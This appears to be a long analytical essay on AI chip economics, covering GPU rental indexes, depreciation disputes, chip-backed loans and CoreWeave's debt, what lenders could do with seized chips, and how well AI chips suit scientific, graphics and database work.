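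Indexes of the same kind can also give different prices. The transaction index rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October, so it stood at about $2.62 in mid-September, nine days after Ornn's index stood at $3.28. Either rents fell by a fifth in those nine days or the two indexes were measuring different things. Ornn's price for the H100 had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within a month, so a change of 10% over a few weeks is weak evidence of a chip's long-run value.

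None of these indexes covers most of the market. Neoclouds rent out much of their capacity on private multi-year contracts, and CoreWeave earns nearly all of its revenue that way.

### Chips waiting for power

Some new chips earn no rent because their owners lack the power to run them. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks, cabinets of Blackwell chips, in August 2026, and roughly $3 billion worth a month after that. Business Insider took these figures from internal emails, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Some American sites did not have enough power for the racks, so Amazon was storing them in warehouses, and one team complained that there was no clear forecast of when it could install them all. A spokesperson said that storing finished racks was "best business practice".

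Amazon's $3 billion a month is about 8% of what Nvidia was earning from data centres in the autumn. The emails give the value of racks Amazon expected to arrive, so we can't infer much from them about how many were still in storage later. On the earlier assumptions, Amazon loses about $90 million in interest and resale value for each month a $3 billion delivery sits in storage. Amazon presumably thinks this is cheaper than being late for the next batch.

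*Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), by Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and critic of the AI industry, argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases that customers take years to install, and that most of the chips are now in storage. The evidence is mainly about Microsoft. The Guardian, working with Zitron, found that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips, and Bloomberg reported that AI chips accounted for only about 2 of its 12 gigawatts of capacity. These figures suggest that Microsoft has installed much less AI hardware than its announcements implied. But they don't show how many chips it has in storage, and Zitron concedes that the 2.2 million may leave out chips set aside for OpenAI. Nvidia's statement in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" doesn't rebut Zitron's claim, because it seems to describe chips that are already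 running.

Data centres can also stand empty for lack of power. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report on two empty data centres in Santa Clara, California, Nvidia's home town. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, and the local utility could not yet supply either.

The shortage of electricity raises the rent of old chips that already have it. Including its share of the server, an H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8, so in late November H100s brought in around $2.30 an hour per kilowatt and B200s around $5.30. A company with both a powered site and a supply of B200s would replace its H100s. As long as few companies have both, H100s will stay in use, and part of their rent pays for the building and the grid connection. Once more sites get power, the chips now in storage will compete with the H100s.

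### The argument over depreciation

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, thinks the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that the industry could understate depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That is almost $59 billion a year, or about 8% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to spend on capital investment in 2026. Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". But fraud is the wrong word for an optimistic estimate when companies publish the lifespans they assume and investors can redo the calculation.

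The argument is that if Nvidia releases a better chip every 12 to 18 months, a chip bought today should stop earning much well before six years are up. The Economist calculated in 2025 that if Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and Meta wrote off their servers over three years, the lower profits would take $780 billion off their combined market value, assuming the ratio of share price to profit stayed the same.

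AI chip rents rose in 2026, which Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, takes as evidence against Burry. Duprey also notes that Burry's claim is about reported earnings and allows for old chips to keep some commercial value, and that the arrival of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, could end the shortage. Huang had joked about giving Hoppers away, but by September he was calling Nvidia's chips durable assets that customers were eager to rent. Nvidia has reasons to say both things, because it sells new chips every year and needs customers to believe that each new chip is much better than the last and will hold its value.

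Ornn makes the most detailed case for old chips, using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anybody can run them on suitable hardware. Customers of these models can look for the cheapest computing, whereas closed models run only where their developers allow. Much of the customers' work, such as testing models in large batches or running agents for hours, does not need a fast reply. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses only a small part of its parameters at each step, Ornn found that an A100 running at full capacity produced a million tokens (word fragments) for 12 cents, compared with 27 cents on an H100 and 15 cents on a B200. On Llama-2-70B, which uses all its parameters at every step, a million tokens cost 28 cents on the A100 and 16 cents on the B200.

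Ornn lists several weaknesses in its evidence. The A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b combine tests on different software set-ups, and the A100's figure for Llama-2-70B is an estimate. The study also does not show that open models caused the A100's rent to rise. Ornn has a commercial interest too, since it sells rental price data and runs a platform for trading computing, and will do better if investors treat old chips as assets worth trading.

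Another weakness of Ornn's cost estimates is that they use rents from 1 September, when new chips were scarce and expensive. The A100 was cheap compared with the B200 partly because the B200's rent was so high. If that rent halved, the B200's cost on gpt-oss-120b would fall to 7.5 cents, and the A100's rent would have to drop by almost 40% to match it.

Ornn also compares one-month rents with rents on longer contracts. For the A100, the five-year rent was 80% of the one-month rent, although the chip would be more than eleven years old when the contract ended. The last column shows the average rent for the fourth and fifth years, calculated from the three-year and five-year rents. If a B200 rents for an average of 69 over three years and 54 over five, the last two years must average 31.

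| Chip | Three-year rent, as % of one-month rent | Five-year rent | Implied rent in years four and five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 (2022) | 68% | 60% | 47% |
| H200 (2023) | 51% | 44% | 33% |
| B200 (2024) | 69% | 54% | 31% |
| B300 (2025) | 61% | 54% | 43% |

These are analysts' estimates, not prices anyone has agreed to trade at. They also weaken the headline finding, because the A100 had already lost most of its value. Owners have invested far more in the newer chips, and Ornn's figures imply that rents for those will fall by about 50% to 70% within about three years.

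Even so, such a fall would not prove Burry right, because rents started so high. The B200 rented for $6.75 in early September, and 31% of that is $2.09. A company that paid $50,000 for the chip and writes it off over six years charges $8,333 a year, or $1.19 for each hour it rents the chip out. Adding 40 cents of running costs gives $1.59 before interest, which $2.09 would cover. But if expected rents for 2029 and 2030 have since fallen by 30% to 40%, as rents on multi-year contracts reportedly did in November, they are now between $1.25 and $1.46. After running costs, the chip would then earn less than its yearly charge, and a six-year life would be too long. This calculation is rough because it mixes two kinds of rent, but it shows that the margin is narrow and that the answer depends on rents in those two years.

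### What shortage rents can show about a glut

High rents for old chips show that the chips still work, that current software runs on them, and that customers will use them when they can't get anything better. So a chip isn't worthless as soon as its successor ships. But these rents are a poor guide to what old chips will earn when customers can get better ones, because the rent of an old chip depends on what a newer one would cost.

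The value of an H100 depends heavily on when a glut begins. If it rents for $2.95 an hour, costs 30 cents an hour to run and is in use 80% of the time, it earns its owner about $18,600 a year. Suppose it can work for four more years, and that rents drop to 50 cents an hour when a glut begins.

| When the glut begins | What the H100 earns over four years, before interest |
|---|---|
| After two years | $39,900 |
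| After one year | $22,800 |
| Now | $5,600 |

The rent just before the glut is the same in every row, but the chip is worth seven times as much in the first row as in the last. Anyone who values the chip from today's rent, such as a bank deciding how much to lend against it, is mostly guessing how long the shortage will last.

The closest available evidence of how AI chips lose value in a slack market comes from 2024 and 2025, when the H100's rent fell about three quarters from its peak in under two years and the cheapest B200 rents fell to roughly break-even. Demand for AI was still growing strongly at the time, and the extra supply came from companies competing for it. In a real glut, demand would be well short of capacity, and rents could fall so far below break-even that many owners would lose most of what they had paid.

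## Who would own the chips after a default

An owner who paid cash for AI chips can wait out a fall in rents, though the chips lose value in the meantime, but an owner who borrowed may have to hand them over. Many neoclouds bought their chips with loans secured by the chips themselves. If the borrower defaults, the lender can seize the chips and usually the contracts under which customers rent them.

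### How a chip-backed loan works

Suppose a neocloud agrees to rent chips to Meta for several years. It sets up a separate company solely for this deal, to hold the chips and the contract. A lender covers a share of the purchase price, called the advance rate, usually in stages as the chips arrive, and the neocloud pays the rest. Meta pays its rent into the separate company's account, and the lender takes interest and repayments from that account before the neocloud gets anything. If the loan goes into default, the lender can seize both the chips and the contract. If the neocloud goes bankrupt over some other debt, its other creditors should have no claim on the chips until this lender has been repaid.

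The venture-capital firm Wing traces this arrangement, in *How the GPU Became Collateral*, to August 2023, when CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion at an advance rate of about 70%. Lenders had made smaller loans against computing equipment before, but none had put billions of dollars' worth of AI chips and the customers' contracts into one company. One lender described the rush to join a later CoreWeave loan as a "food fight", according to 9fin's *Cache flow GPU financings*. Investors' main worry was what the chips would be worth later, so the loan repaid its principal steadily instead of all at the end.

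Suppose the chips cost 100 and the loan is 80. In the first year, the rent repays a fifth of the loan, leaving 64 owed. If the neocloud then defaults and the chips sell for 40, the lender recovers 62.5% of what it is owed. With an advance rate of 50%, the loan would have been 50, the neocloud would owe 40 after a year, and the same sale would repay the lender in full.

The table continues the example and assumes the borrower repays a fifth of the original loan each year. The chips lose a quarter of their value in a normal year and 60% in the year a glut begins. The last column is the same whichever year the glut begins.

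| End of year | Owed on a loan of 80 | Owed on a loan of 50 | Chips' value with no glut | Chips' value if a glut has begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 48 | 30 | 56 | 30 |
| 3 | 32 | 20 | 42 | 23 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 32 | 17 |

Without a glut, either lender could sell the chips at any time for more than it was owed. In a glut, the lender that lent 80 would lose money on a default in any of the first three years, while the lender that lent 50 would always get its money back.

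The contract can be worth more than the chips. If Meta must keep paying for another four years, and its payments leave 25 a year after running costs, the lender can take over the contract and collect 100. That is enough to repay the 64, even though the chips would sell for only 40. This works only if Meta stays solvent and somebody keeps the chips running. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that under CoreWeave's published contracts, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. If a neocloud fails badly enough to stop the service, the lender could therefore lose the contract payments, the most valuable part of its collateral.

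Lenders set their terms largely by who the customer is. One CoreWeave loan has an advance rate of 90% on one class of contract and 75% on another, and the customers are reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI. The investment newsletter article *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares all seven of the company's chip-backed loans. Their advance rates range from 60% to 90%, and their interest rates from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above the benchmark.

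The contract doesn't always last as long as the loan. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it run for about three on average, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If CoreWeave repaid the loan evenly, it would still owe two-fifths when the contracts ended, and would have to raise that money by renting out three-year-old chips at the market rate at that time. The repayment schedule is not public, and lenders may have asked for larger payments early.

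Other clauses move risk from the lender to the neocloud. Two of CoreWeave's older loans require repayments large enough to keep the expected income from the contracts at 1.4 times the payments still due. Under one of them, if CoreWeave agrees to a cheaper or shorter contract with a customer, its repayments stay the same unless the lenders consent to lower them, and CoreWeave has to make up the difference from its other funds.

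### CoreWeave's debt

Investors were still happy to lend to CoreWeave and its landlords in June 2026, but that changed in October. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% in one day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report. The yield on bonds it had sold in April, meaning the return to someone who bought them at the new lower price, passed 16%. The average for companies with low credit ratings that week was 8.41%, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt. Analysts expected it to lose $2.1 billion in 2026 on revenue of nearly $13 billion, while it spent $35–39 billion on equipment and buildings.

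Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured amount each year. If bondholders lost 60% of their money in a default, a seller of this insurance would break even with a one-in-six chance of default each year, or about 60% over five years. Reuters gives 63%. These figures probably overstate the chance of default that investors expect, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for the average loss. MarketPulse's *CoreWeave under pressure from mounting debt* also cautions that the percentage depends on a model's assumptions.

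CoreWeave's managers replied that its signed contracts were enough to cover its debts. At the end of June it had $104 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026), although part of it depends on CoreWeave having the capacity ready and delivering the service. That is about twice the debt, but CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, staff and buildings out of it. It also has to buy many of the chips before it can earn the revenue, so the contracts are better evidence that it can repay the loans on chips already in use than that it can deliver everything it has promised.

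A fall in bond prices costs the borrower nothing until it has to borrow again. CoreWeave was already paying an average of 7.9% on its debt at the end of September, or about $4 billion a year on $50 billion. During the third quarter, the amount it must repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion.

On 10 November CoreWeave told analysts that it did not intend to sell more unsecured debt, which gives the lender no claim on particular assets, through 2027 at such yields. It said chip-backed loans could pay for 70% to 100% of the equipment in each deal, and that it would collect about $9 billion from customers in advance over the next three months. Cape Fear Advisors compares this plan with CoreWeave's accounts, which show that its debt had grown by $25.9 billion in nine months. Only $8.0 billion of that was in chip-backed loans, and $14.5 billion was the kind of unsecured debt it now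 meant to avoid. The plan could work, since customers are paying early, but it requires a large change in where the money comes from.

CoreWeave's bonds kept falling. On 25 November one due in 2031 was yielding 18%, and insurance against default had reached a record 13.14% a year, according to Ehsan's *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026). On the same day, banks were preparing a chip-backed loan for CoreWeave at 7% to 7.5%. By 4 December it had raised $4.35 billion for six years at 3 percentage points above the benchmark, and investors had offered more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). A separate company owes the money, and the loan is secured by the chips that serve a Meta contract.

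Both prices make sense, because the lenders at 7% expect Meta to repay them and can take the chips if it doesn't, while the bondholders get only what is left after the lenders on each deal are repaid. The bondholders' position is even worse because CoreWeave itself guarantees most of the chip-backed loans. With such a guarantee, the lender in the example above, who was owed 64 and sold the chips for 40, could claim the missing 24 from the neocloud, in competition with the bondholders.

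CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had not defaulted by early December 2026, and chips were still scarce. If it defaulted in such a market, the lenders with a claim on chips would probably get most or all of their money back, and the unsecured creditors would bear most of the loss. Its seven chip-backed loans came to about $17.6 billion at the end of September, only around a third of its debt.

### Buildings and big companies

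Some other AI debt is secured by buildings instead of chips. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% in June 2026 to pay for a data centre that CoreWeave will use. Applied Digital had paid 10% the previous November. If the tenant fails, the lenders still have a building that will last for decades and has a power connection, but they need a new tenant. Property lenders therefore prefer tenants with good credit ratings, and neoclouds make a building harder to finance, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*.

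A long-lived building is safe collateral only if the loan is smaller than the building's value. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) mentions a borrower who wanted a loan of 150% of the construction cost. A lender who agreed would be relying on the tenant's lease, because selling the building for its full construction cost would repay only two-thirds of the loan. A lender who lent more cautiously against chips could recover a larger share of the loan.

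| Debt | Who repays it in normal times | What the lender can seize | When the lender is most likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-backed loan | The customer in the contract | Chips and the contract | A glut in the first few years |
| Bonds on a building | The tenant | Land, building and power connection | The tenant fails and nobody else needs the site |
| A neocloud's unsecured bonds | The neocloud | Nothing in particular | The neocloud fails for any reason |
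| A large cloud company's general debt | All of the company's businesses | Nothing in particular | Only if the whole company gets into trouble |

Large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google can repay their debts with income from their other businesses, so in a glut they would report losses on their chips and keep them. The four biggest spenders will lay out roughly twenty times as much as CoreWeave in 2026, so most AI chips would probably never go through a default. Their owners would decide whether to run them, rent them out cheaply or switch them off.

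### How scarce credit affects rents

A lender who fears a glut can ask the neocloud to put in more of its own money. If the lender advances 80% of the chips' price, a neocloud with $1 billion can buy $5 billion of chips. At 50%, it can buy $2 billion. If many neoclouds can borrow less, fewer chips reach the rental market and every customer pays more. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) argued in July that finance would become one of the biggest obstacles to adding capacity, as data-centre space had been in 2025 and chip production in early 2026.

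Higher interest rates have the same effect. The $30,000 chip that had to rent for $1.80 an hour to break even at 10% interest would have to rent for about $2.14 at 18%. Neoclouds would stop buying chips until they expected rents that high. At that rent, owners who had borrowed at 10% would keep the extra 34 cents an hour. Their chips would also hold their value better, so existing lenders would benefit from other lenders' caution.

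CoreWeave's recent loans do not show a general cut in advance rates. Its August loan covers up to 70% of the equipment, and in November the company said the next one would cover more than 90%. Lenders seem instead to be treating borrowers differently depending on their customers. Borrowers without a customer like Meta have a harder time, though Elon Musk exaggerated when he wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). The Meta loan drew $10 billion of offers, and Musk had a commercial interest, since SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for chips and rents them out in competition with neoclouds. Nebius, another neocloud, took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the market in riskier bonds to reopen (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Neoclouds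 Stack*), and it will have to find longer-term money within a year.

Scarce credit can also lower rents if it reduces customers' borrowing. AI start-ups rent chips with money from investors and lenders, and costlier borrowing was one reason rents on long contracts fell in November. So the effect on rents depends on whether lenders first turn away the neoclouds or their customers.

### Who would buy seized chips

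If a neocloud ran out of money while chips were scarce, the obvious buyer would be the customer already using them. A customer such as Meta would have reason to pay the lender well or find a new operator, to avoid having to replace its computing capacity in a tight market. Other cloud companies would bid too. Used chips have been holding their price in such conditions. Barkr's (2026) index, which tracks resale prices for the same models over time, was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024.

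In a glut, the natural buyers would have idle chips of their own and little access to loans, the same fire-sale problem that the failed fibre carriers had. Feeley expects companies with good credit ratings and their own power supplies to buy instead, paying for the sites and treating the chips as inventory. That seems right for older chips, but a buyer of a powered site would probably keep the newest ones running. Nvidia, which already backs many neoclouds, could also bid, to keep cheap used chips from competing with its new ones.

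Moving the chips would be expensive. Nvidia's latest systems come as racks that weigh more than a tonne, need liquid cooling and draw over 100 kilowatts, so a buyer needs a building designed for them. The racks also earn nothing while they are being moved. If they are worth 40 and lose a quarter of their value in a year, taking three months to remove and reinstall them would lose the owner about 2.5, on top of shipping and labour costs.

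Many neoclouds rent their buildings, so a lender who seizes the chips and leaves them in place must keep paying the rent and the electricity bill. The landlord has debts of its own and may have no other tenant in a glut, so both sides have a reason to agree on a lower rent. If power were still scarce, the landlord could instead refuse to lower the rent and offer the space to somebody with newer chips. The lender would then have to move the racks or sell the chips at a low price.

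American export controls would shrink the pool of bidders. Chinese companies would be natural buyers if American ones had too many chips, but selling them many of the more advanced models requires a licence, which the American government may refuse. Software is probably a smaller obstacle. Customers still rent Nvidia's A100 six years after its launch, so a buyer of two-year-old chips can expect several more years of working software, though it may have to negotiate new support contracts with Nvidia.

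The people who run the chips may matter more than any of this. A $5 billion loan to Musk's company xAI, arranged by Morgan Stanley in June 2025, gives the lenders the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it out until they are repaid. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that they would want to. Data-centre chips fail at about 9% a year, a figure McNulty traces to a technical report by Meta. At that rate, Colossus would have about 50 failures a day, and an investment firm has no engineers to deal with them. If the staff leave after a default, the cluster could lose much of its value before the lenders find an operator.

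So lenders would usually do better to take over the company that owns the chips and leave them in place, with the same staff and customers if possible. The chips would keep working, as the bankrupt carriers' networks and Suntech's factory did, and their new owner could likewise undercut neoclouds still repaying loans on chips bought at full price.

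## What AI chips can compute besides AI

A lender that takes over a cluster of AI chips in a glut, or whoever buys them, has to find uses for them. Lower rents would bring back some AI customers. Beyond that, the chips' value depends on what people in other fields would pay to use them. An AI chip can run almost any calculation that splits into many parallel parts, but most such calculations leave its most expensive circuits idle, and for several jobs a much cheaper machine does as well or better.

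### What the silicon is for

A data-centre GPU has three expensive features that neural networks need. Matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, do most of the arithmetic in training and running a model by multiplying large grids of low-precision numbers. High-bandwidth memory and large on-chip caches keep the matrix units supplied with numbers. Fast links let dozens of chips work on one model together. Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, has 896 matrix units, 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and links that carry 3.6 terabytes a second. Nvidia does not publish how much of the silicon each part takes up. Most jobs other than AI depend on the chip's thousands of general-purpose cores, which are inherited from graphics cards.

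Precision is the number of digits a computer keeps for each number. Double precision (64-bit) keeps about 16 significant digits, 32-bit arithmetic about seven and 16-bit arithmetic about three. Suppose a weather model stores the temperature of a patch of air as 288 kelvin. Near that value, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.25 apart, so if each step warms the air by a thousandth of a degree, the stored temperature never changes. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap is 0.00003, so the model records the warming.

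Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers, which need smaller circuits. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles, so a designer can fit dozens of 8-bit multipliers in the space of one 64-bit one.

The table shows how Nvidia has used that space. The speeds, in trillions of operations a second, come from Nvidia's data sheets for the A100, H100, B200 and Rubin, and from its product page for the B300. AI precision here means 8-bit floating-point numbers, or 16-bit for the A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high for the first four chips, but those apply only when half the numbers in one matrix are zero.

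| Chip | Double precision | AI precision | AI speed as a multiple of double-precision speed | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 9.7 | 312 | 32 | 2.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 34 | 1,979 | 58 | 3.4 |
| B200 (2024) | 37 | 4,500 | 122 | 7.7 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.25 | 4,500 | 3,600 | about 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 17,500 | 530 | 22 |

From the H100 to Rubin, AI speed rose ninefold while double-precision speed stayed the same. In between, Nvidia removed almost all double-precision capacity from the B300, leaving it slower at such calculations than the company's RTX 5090 gaming card, which manages about 1.6 trillion double-precision operations a second. Nvidia restored that capacity in Rubin, so the B300 looks like an exception, but it matters because it belongs to the same family as the chips in the GB300 racks that Amazon was storing in warehouses in 2026.

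### Why memory speed often matters more

These peak speeds exaggerate how much the H100 can do for a scientist and how badly the B300 would do. A double-precision number takes up 8 bytes, so the H100's memory can deliver about 420 billion of them a second. To keep the chip's double-precision units busy, a program would have to do about 80 operations on each number it fetches. Multiplying two large matrices involves more than that, but multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, a common step in simulations, involves about two.

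The next table gives each chip's highest possible double-precision speed, in trillions of operations a second, given its arithmetic and memory limits.

| Chip | 2 operations per number fetched | 10 operations | 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| H100 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 34 |
| B200 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 37 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rubin | 5.5 | 28 | 33 |

The B300 is faster than the H100 in the first column, although the H100 does double-precision arithmetic 27 times as fast. At ten operations per number the B300 is three times slower than the H100, and at a hundred it is far slower. Rubin is more than six times as fast as the H100 in the first two columns, although it does double-precision arithmetic no faster.

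Measurements fit this simple model. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested scientific routines on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. On one of the two pieces of silicon in an Ascend 910C, multiplying matrices in 16-bit arithmetic reached 324 trillion operations a second, 85.5% of the theoretical peak. Matrix-by-column routines in 32-bit arithmetic reached only 0.7 to 1.5 trillion. The chip's memory can deliver 400 billion 32-bit numbers a second, which at two operations each allows 0.8 trillion, though some routines beat that limit by reusing numbers already on the chip. These routines ran only slightly faster on the 910C than on the previous model, the 910B, which had the same memory speed.

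### Physical simulation and weather

Simulations of air, water, engines and oil reservoirs divide space into small cells and repeatedly update each cell from its neighbours. They need fast memory, fast communication between chips and enough numerical precision that small changes aren't lost to rounding. AI chips have very fast memory and communication, but whether they are precise enough depends on the chip model and the program.

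Many of these programs don't need double precision throughout. The European weather centre ECMWF has run its main forecasting model largely in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021. *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (2026) points out that halving the number of bits doubles the rate at which numbers arrive from memory, which usually limits the speed of such programs. Lower precision therefore speeds up fluid simulation about twofold, far less than the 58-fold difference in the H100's arithmetic speeds. Using 16 bits is riskier. The largest number in the standard 16-bit format is about 65,000, and air pressure at sea level is about 101,000 pascals, so a program would have to store pressure in other units or as a difference from a typical value.

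Nvidia's GPUs already run much of the standard software in this field, so a laboratory that rented a surplus H100 could often start with little new programming. Scientists also buy the same chips as AI companies. According to Nvidia (2026), the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and, in the United States, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and Los Alamos National Laboratory are building supercomputers with Rubin chips.

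Old chips also compete better with new ones in scientific computing than in AI. Nvidia projects that its Rubin chips will run fluid and seismic programs three to four times as fast as its Hopper chips, such as the H100, but its comparison allows each Rubin chip 1,800 watts against 700, so the gain per watt is only 1.2 to 1.6 times. For running one large language model, Nvidia projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as much output per megawatt as Blackwell, which is newer than Hopper. These are the seller's projections, and the chips may not draw their full power. Still, a laboratory has much less reason than an AI company to pay extra for the latest chip, which would help the owners of old H100s if AI customers left.

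### Rough answers and corrections

One of the two main ways to get accurate results from low-precision hardware is iterative refinement, in which the computer finds a rough answer, measures the error precisely and corrects it. To solve 3x = 1 to three digits, for example, it first gets x = 0.333. It then calculates in double precision that 3 × 0.333 = 0.999, which is 0.001 too small. Next it solves 3d = 0.001, again to three digits, and adds the result, d = 0.000333, to x to get 0.333333. Each round adds about three correct digits.

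This saves time on large sets of equations because almost all the work goes into the first rough solution. For 100,000 equations with 100,000 unknowns, the first solution takes about 670 trillion operations and each correction about 40 billion. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) describes a standard supercomputer test that uses this method, in which the machine does most of the solving in 16-bit or lower precision and then recovers the lost accuracy.

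Xue and colleagues ran this test on three generations of Ascend chips, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. The Ascend chips did the big matrix multiplications, but the corrections and other sensitive steps had to be done in double precision on ordinary processors in the same servers. In a second program, which breaks a large matrix into simpler parts, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic could stop the calculation from reaching an answer. Repeating one step two or three times fixed this.

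Refinement can fail when the equations are so sensitive that small rounding errors change the answer a lot, and it saves little time when memory speed limits the calculation. Xue and colleagues also note that their selection of programs underrepresents irregular ones, which access scattered parts of memory or contain many conditional steps and suit AI chips least.

The second method, emulation, builds precise numbers out of less precise ones. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, doing four small multiplications and adding the results with the right number of zeros. Emulating double precision takes many more pieces. Nvidia lists an emulated double-precision speed of up to 150 trillion operations a second for Blackwell, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed, and 200 trillion for Rubin.

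Those figures apply only to multiplying matrices. For other calculations, Rubin can do 33 trillion ordinary double-precision operations a second, and its memory may not supply data fast enough to sustain even that. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Nvidia considers emulation as accurate as real double-precision hardware, while AMD, whose chips compete on double precision, doubts that this holds in real physical simulations. Errors may build up differently in each program, so a laboratory would have to check its own.

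Nvidia's design changes can undo the work of adapting programs to its chips. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026) and *Accelerating Density Fitting with Adaptive-precision and 8-bit Integer on AI Accelerators* (2026) use 8-bit integer arithmetic for precise chemistry calculations. The B200 is very fast at this arithmetic, but Nvidia's product page lists the B300 at one twenty-fourth of that speed, and Rubin is also far slower than the B200. Programs that rely on 8-bit integer arithmetic would need rewriting for the newer chips, even though those chips are faster at AI.

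Programmers also have to find arithmetic errors. According to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026), many programming languages give weak support for detecting them, and a compiler can disrupt a carefully arranged calculation when it tries to speed up the program. If a number grows too big for its format, the program may keep running and produce meaningless results.

### Chemistry

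Molecular dynamics, a method used in computational chemistry, simulates the movement of atoms in tiny time steps. It mostly uses 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose cores. AI chips can run it, but so can gaming cards. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) describes a program that ran on one such card, an RTX 5090, using forces learned by neural networks. Its median speed over 106 test cases was 109 million atom-steps a second (the number of atoms multiplied by the number of steps). With 15.1 million atoms of silicon, it reached 142 million, or about nine steps a second.

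Nvidia projects that Blackwell will deliver only 1.3 times Hopper's performance on GROMACS and LAMMPS, two widely used molecular-dynamics programs, with a power limit 1.7 times as high. A chemist would therefore have little reason to pay more for a Blackwell chip than for a Hopper.

Quantum chemistry calculates how electrons behave, and much of it consists of multiplying very large matrices, which suits AI chips well. In *Large scale quantum chemistry with tensor processing units*, Pederson, Kozlowski and colleagues (2022) used 512 cores of Google's TPUs to model a cluster of 10,327 water molecules. Their method needs about eight times as much work when the number of molecules doubles, so chemists usually apply it to much smaller systems or use approximations. The calculation was the largest of its type at the time, with 247,848 orbitals, the functions that describe where electrons can be.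 One matrix of that size in double precision fills about 490 gigabytes, so the calculation also relied on the fast links between the chips. The result shows that TPUs can do serious scientific work outside AI, but several of the team worked at Google or related companies, and a chemistry department would find the same work harder.

### Graphics, games and video

Cryptocurrency miners could sell their graphics cards to gamers, but owners of AI chips mostly can't, because these chips have little capacity for graphics. Only two of the H100's 66 pairs of processors, or 3% of its general-purpose capacity, can run graphics programs (Nvidia, 2022). Those two pairs have 512 small cores, fewer than the 640 in the GTX 1050, a budget gaming card from 2016. The H100 also lacks the ray-tracing circuits that modern games use to calculate light and shadow, though Nvidia includes them in the graphics version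 of Blackwell.

The H100 and B200 are also poorly suited to game streaming, in which the player's computer only displays video from a data centre. The data centre has to draw the game and compress each frame before sending it. Each chip has seven video decoders, which unpack compressed video, but no encoder to compress it. The server's ordinary processors could compress the video instead, but the chips would still draw the game too slowly.

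Without a video encoder, AI chips also can't do most of the work of video websites, which convert each upload into many sizes and formats. They do have decoders, because AI companies feed video to their models. The chips can therefore help to search or label a video library, but that is also AI work, and demand for it would fall with the rest in a glut. AI chips can render film effects, because software can trace light on general-purpose cores, but graphics cards with special circuits for this are faster.

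### Databases, finance and mining

Database queries mostly compare and match values, which takes little floating-point arithmetic but does need fast memory, and AI chips have that. Nvidia's Blackwell chip also has a circuit for unpacking compressed data. Nvidia projects that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips will join database tables 18 times as fast as 72 ordinary server processors, at a fifth of the total cost for the same work. If both figures hold, the rack costs about 3.6 times as much to own as the processors. A glut would lower the rack's purchase price and increase its cost advantage.

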